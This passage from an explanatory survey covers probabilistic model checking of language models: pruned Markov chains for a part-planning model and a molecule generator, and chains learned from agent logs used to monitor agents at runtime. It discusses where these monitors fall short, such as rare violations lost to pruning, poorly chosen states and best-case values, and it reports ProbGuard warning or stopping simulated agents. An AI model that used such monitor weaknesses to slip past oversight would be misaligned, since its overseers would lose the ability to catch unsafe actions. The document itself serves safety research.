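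A correctly ordered plan has one operation that shapes the part, then any number that remove material, then any number that finish the surface. For versions trained on at least 10% of the parts, the chains contained no misordered plans. By the theorem, the average misordering probability could still be as high as 15.5% for the 10% version and 2.6% for the 70% version. The most likely violation found in the 1% version had a probability of 0.0035 and began with grinding, a finishing operation, before any shaping.

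In a test on 50 parts per version, five rounds of refinement reduced the median leftover probability only a little, from 0.163 to 0.120 for the 10% version and from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version.

The researchers also varied the temperature. For the 30% and 70% versions, at least 97% of parts still had provably ordered plans at temperatures up to 1, but the share fell sharply at 1.3. They therefore call temperatures up to 1 the safe range. But a higher temperature also moves more probability to tokens below the 0.5% threshold, so the drop may come from the pruning rather than from misordered plans.

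The same probabilities can predict the benefit of sampling several plans and keeping one that passes a check. If a single plan passes with probability p, at least one of N plans passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For the 1% version at temperature 0.5, ten samples almost always included a correctly ordered plan. They included the reference plan only 56% of the time, because a correctly ordered plan can still be wrong for the part. Greedy decoding produced the reference plan 47% of the time.

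### A molecule generator

The second test used a model that generates molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents ethanol as CCO. The model has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short prompts, such as a single carbon atom, and used the chemistry program RDKit to check whether each completed string described a possible molecule. A string can follow the grammar of SMILES and still be chemically impossible if, for instance, an atom has too many bonds.

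The chains had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. Building one took about eight minutes on a laptop, and checking it took 43 seconds. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, the probability of generating a completed string averaged 0.248 and the probability of generating a valid molecule averaged 0.084, so about 66% of the completed probability belonged to invalid molecules.

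That percentage covers only the quarter of the probability that the chains retained as completed strings, and the pruning rules favour unusual strings, so it does not measure how often the generator fails. A string is kept only if its total probability is at least 1 in 10,000, but a generator that can produce many different molecules may give each typical one a much lower probability. By the theorem, the true probability of a valid molecule, averaged over these 90 prompts, could be anywhere from 0.084 to about 0.84.

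Sampling would give a much better estimate here. Running the network 13,150 times, once for each state in an average chain, would generate about 650 strings of 20 tokens. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is enough to estimate the probability of a valid molecule to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

For the planner, the chain is far more efficient than sampling. Building a chain for the 70% version takes about as many network runs as writing a single plan, and it gives guaranteed bounds that are 2.6 percentage points apart on average. Pruned chains therefore work well for models that are nearly certain of every token and poorly for models with many plausible continuations.

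### Other prompts and longer texts

Each chain covers only one prompt. The program queries the network without analysing its weights, so a result for "athlete" proves nothing about "contestant". In practice, a program could still cover the planner completely by building a chain for each of its 7,840 possible inputs. This is infeasible for a chatbot, whose users can type any of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, as well as longer ones.

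The texts are also short. LLMCHECKER checked two to ten tokens ahead, and Spieker and colleagues stopped at 20, which is roughly 15 English words. Checks this short cannot detect a violation that appears in the third paragraph of an answer.

For safety, the most important limit is that a result of zero does not rule out a violation. The method prunes unlikely paths by design, and rare failures are likely to be among them. Proving that a violation has a probability below one in a million would require a leftover probability below one in a million, and even the best version of the planner leaves more than 10,000 times that.

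### Markov chains learned from agent logs

A language-model agent is a program that lets a model call tools, such as a search engine or a compiler, and adds the results to the prompt. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) describes an agent as an MDP in which the choices are the inputs from users and tools, and the model supplies the probabilities. Fixing the inputs gives a Markov chain, but its states still contain the whole history. Because one task can take dozens of calls and many thousands of tokens, the tree of prefixes would be far too large to build.

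Researchers therefore replace the history with a few abstract states and estimate the probabilities by counting transitions in logs, much as the TaxiNet study counted misread images. They differ mainly in how they choose the states.

In some tools, people define the states. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) monitors an agent that repairs software, with states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". It uses the agent's behaviour to update an MDP after each tool call and regularly passes the MDP to Storm. For *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), experts list yes-or-no facts, and each possible combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from the current state, and ProbGuard intervenes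 if this falls below a threshold.

Other tools derive the states from the logs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) trains a decision tree to predict the agent's next tool call from recorded variables, such as the number of files written, and uses each leaf as a state. Storm then checks the resulting MDP. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which clusters similar steps but does not yet connect to PRISM or Storm.

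*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and their results into categories. A learning algorithm called Alergia then arranges the logs in a tree and merges points that have statistically similar continuations. The method resembles learning automata from recurrent networks, except that Alergia compares frequencies instead of yes-or-no answers.

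The choice of states matters because the chain's predictions depend only on the current state. Suppose a coding agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 impossible ones. It passes the tests on the first try for each easy task and gives up after ten failed tries on each impossible one. The logs contain 550 test runs, of which 50 end in success, 50 end in giving up and 450 lead to another try. With a single state for "running the tests", the chain gives a 50% chance of eventual success, which is correct at the start of a task. But it still gives 50% after nine failures, when the true chance is zero.

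This would badly mislead a tool that monitors an agent as it works. Alergia could avoid the mistake by keeping the first try separate from later ones, since what follows the first is so different. TraceToChain is designed to detect the mistake by testing whether the last two steps predict the next one better than the last step alone. The test rejected the simple chain in all 15 simulated cases where the next step depended on the last two.

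TraceToChain's predictions were also good on simulated logs from seven types of agent. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the observed share by at most 5.3 percentage points. However, Markov chains generated these logs, so the experiment does not show that the method works for actual agents.

Estimates from few logs are also unreliable. If an agent passes through a state 30 times without failing, the true failure rate there could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. TriCEGAR would give the failure a probability of zero, because it treats a step that never occurred as impossible. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every permitted step, so with four permitted steps it would give the failure a probability of 1/34, or 2.9%.

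Wang and colleagues calculate that for household tasks they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task, to estimate probabilities to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, but they used 30. They acknowledge that even enough runs would not correct for badly chosen states.

Using an MDP causes another problem for AgentGuard and TriCEGAR. In TriCEGAR, Storm computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both values describe the best case, although Koohestani and colleagues suggest using such values as conservative risk indicators. An agent that chooses its tools badly could fail far more often. The minimum probability of success and the maximum probability of failure would be conservative, and a Markov chain that includes how often the agent picks each tool would describe its actual behaviour.

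A learned chain can still be useful when its probabilities are rough. Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response when the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent in its prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping the agent prevented most unsafe runs, but mainly because it also prevented most of the work. The warnings were a reasonable compromise. These results come from observed runs, so they do not depend on whether the chain's probabilities were accurate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used chains learned from 20 runs per computer to advise a smaller language model. The smaller model broke in on 17 of 60 attempts with the best of four forms of advice, and on 3 of 60 without advice.

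Guarantees require much more data. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using PRISM to check statements such as "the agent accesses data without authentication with probability below 0.01". Showing this with 95% confidence from complete runs alone takes 299 runs without a violation. Using a learned Markov chain can reduce this number only by combining steps from different runs, which is valid only if the chain's states capture everything in the agent's history that affects what it does next.
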